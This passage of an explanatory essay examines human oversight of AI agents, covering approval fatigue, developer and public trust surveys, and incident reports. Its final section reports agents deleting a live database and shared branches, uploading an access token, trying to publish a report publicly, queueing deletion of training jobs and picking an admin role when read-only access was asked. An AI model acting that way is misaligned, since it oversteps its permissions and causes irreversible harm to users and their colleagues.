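Interviews by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, partly support this reply. The 17 developers, most of them experienced programmers and heavy users of agents, did much of their supervising outside the approval prompts. They restricted what the agent could do before it started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the results. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so other users may do these things less.

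But the developers also took shortcuts, such as treating code as correct once it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues, who share an author with the interview study, see such shortcuts as evidence for their position. An agent can write code that passes every test and still does the wrong thing, just as Dana's assistant can send a correctly formatted invitation for the wrong day.

Both sides could be right, since supervision can change form and weaken at the same time. They disagree mainly about whether experienced users catch the errors that matter. The interruption rate can't show whether they do, because it counts a well-timed correction and an impatient click equally. The experiment with planted commands supports approval fatigue within a session, but not the claim that people lose skills over months of use. Mitchell and colleagues base that claim on research into older automation,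 early studies of chatbots and users' own accounts, and the feedback loop they propose is still a hypothesis.

They do propose planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the user notices, which could help decide the question. A researcher could test the same people in their first week and again after six months. If Anthropic is right, users should catch more of the errors the second time, even while approving fewer actions by hand.

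Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize while the work is under way. They want to keep supervision, and their remedies include letting users review a finished batch of related actions together, having them practice the work without AI, and enforcing breaks. Batch review would suit Dana, who could look through the day's twenty calendar changes at once instead of answering twenty prompts.

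### What people say about trust

Usage records don't show whether someone who clicks "yes" feels confident or resigned, so researchers also have to ask users. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Huang and colleagues had a version of Claude interview 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries over one week in December 2025. The most common concern was unreliability, at 26.7 percent, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3 percent.

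These figures come from a question about whether AI could develop in ways contrary to the person's vision or values. Answers could therefore include worries about the future as well as complaints about current products, and each person could raise several. Huang and colleagues also found that 37 percent of people discussed unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions somewhere in the interview, most of them from their own experience, while 22 percent described AI as helping them decide. Many people described both. Lawyers were especially likely to have encountered unreliable answers, but they also reported the highest rates of benefit to their decisions.

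The study's "unreliability" category combines how often AI is wrong with how much effort it takes to find out. One American complained that an assistant sounded sure but was often wrong, which put a permanent "fact-check tax" on everything it said. That person might have minded the same number of errors less if they had been easier to spot. The category can't show how many others felt this way, so it doesn't help much in separating predictability from performance. Everyone in the sample had a Claude account, so it also leaves out people who had tried AI and given it up.

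Software developers report using AI tools more but trusting them less. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reports that 84 percent of developers in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey used or planned to use AI tools, up from 76 percent a year earlier. The share who trusted the accuracy of the output fell from 43 to 33 percent. According to Tech Brew (2025), the share who actively distrusted it rose from 31 to 46 percent.

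Use has continued to grow. In an April survey by Stack Overflow (2026), 37 percent of respondents used AI agents at work daily, compared with 14 percent in 2025. Trust seems at first to have recovered spectacularly. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that more than 87 percent of respondents have some trust in AI output and calls this a huge increase. But the new question asked how much people trusted the output "as part of your workflow," and it offered a different kind of answer:

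| Answer | Share of 14,304 respondents |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87 percent figure includes everyone who chose an answer beginning with "I trust it," whatever condition followed. Someone who said in 2025 that they distrusted AI's accuracy could have chosen the most popular answer in 2026 without changing their mind. By Lee and See's definition, that answer describes little trust, because a person who can easily verify the output is hardly vulnerable to its errors. Only 23 percent said they trusted AI for many tasks, and fewer than 7 percent included important decisions.

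Neither survey represents developers in general. Our World in Data notes that frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the site's survey, and that in 2026 the company reworded its question about AI use.

The conditions in these answers help explain how use can grow without trust. Suppose the assistant saves Dana five minutes on each email, checking it takes one minute, and one email in ten is so bad that she has to start again. Over ten emails, she saves 45 minutes on the nine good ones and spends 10 minutes checking all ten, so she comes out 35 minutes ahead without trusting any of them. If checking took six minutes, she would lose time by checking every email, and the assistant would be worth using only if she trusted it enough to skip some checks.

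Developers seem to follow this logic when deciding where to use AI. Of those who develop with it, 67 percent generate code in areas they know well, but only 20 percent use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). Familiar code is easier to check, and a mistake in it does less harm before release. The same person can therefore distrust AI and still use it daily, relying on it for one kind of work and keeping it away from another.

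Frequent users also see more errors. If 2 percent of answers are wrong, someone who asks 100 questions a week will see about two errors a week, while someone who asks five will see about one every ten weeks. The heavier user has more reason to call the tool inaccurate, but also more practice in working around its faults. Seeing more errors doesn't always lower stated trust. In a March survey by Stack Overflow (2026) about learning with AI, 38 percent of daily users named lack of trust in the results as a barrier, compared with 47 percent of weekly users. Experience may have reassured the daily users, or people who trusted AI more may have become daily users.

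The best recent data on the general public come from Anthropic's (2026) survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over. The polling firm YouGov collected the answers online in November and December 2025 and weighted them to match the population. Only 15 percent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, fewer than trusted the federal government. This question was about institutions, so Dana could distrust the company that makes her assistant and still be quite confident that the assistant can move a meeting.

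The same survey covered 14 kinds of work. Three-quarters of respondents thought AI was at least as good as people at research, yet nearly half wanted no AI involvement in research in their own job. So believing that a system performs well isn't enough to make someone want to rely on it. People were still more willing to accept AI in the tasks they thought it did best. The survey didn't measure how predictable AI seemed, so its results can't show whether predictability or performance matters more.

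### Destructive actions

Reports of serious incidents describe the results of misplaced reliance. When Replit's coding agent deleted a live database in 2025, the founder learned of it too late to intervene. The PocketOS deletion in April 2026 was less damaging than it first appeared, because the startup's cloud host recovered the data even though the backups had also been deleted. The host's decision to delay more deletions by 48 hours makes the same error less harmful but does not make the agent more reliable.

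Anthropic logs incidents among its own staff. In one, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches," meaning separate lines of work on a program. The agent deleted branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Anthropic classifies this as irreversible, though a colleague who still had a copy of a branch could upload it again. In another case, the agent uploaded an engineer's access token, which works like a password, to an internal computing cluster. The engineer could cancel the token, but that would not erase what anyone had already learned by using it.

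Users in such cases had made ordinary requests and expected the agent to stay within the usual limits. When someone said "cancel my job," the agent looked for the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, even though that job could have belonged to someone else. A human colleague would probably have asked which job. Dana takes the same risk if she tells her assistant to "tidy up the client folder" and assumes it will keep the signed contracts.

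Anthropic's main response was the automated check that later became the default. It has since described three actions that the check stopped inside the company:

- After failing to upload a report to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site.
- During a long session, it tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of running software and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress.
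- When someone asked for read-only access to billing records, it chose a role with full administrative control.

A company announcing a safety feature will naturally pick examples where the feature worked. Anthropic does recommend that people still review changes to important live systems themselves.

None of these reports recorded whether the users trusted agents less afterwards, so they can't show how long such an error keeps people away. They show that good experience offers little protection against a rare disaster. If Dana completes 750 sessions without a disaster, she can be 95 percent confident only that disasters happen in fewer than about one in 250 sessions. If the true rate were one in 1,000, she would have a 47 percent chance of seeing none in 750 sessions and feeling entirely safe.

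Dana can learn from incident reports that such a loss is possible and what to back up, but not how often it happens, because the reports leave out the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Companies have session counts, but they can't tell whether Dana read a prompt before she accepted it, and a survey months later would depend on her memory of how careful she had been. A company could learn some of this by following the same users from their first session and occasionally asking what they had just approved and how far they trusted the agent with that task. It would also have to contact people who stopped using the agent, since their reasons for leaving appear in neither its records nor a survey of current customers.
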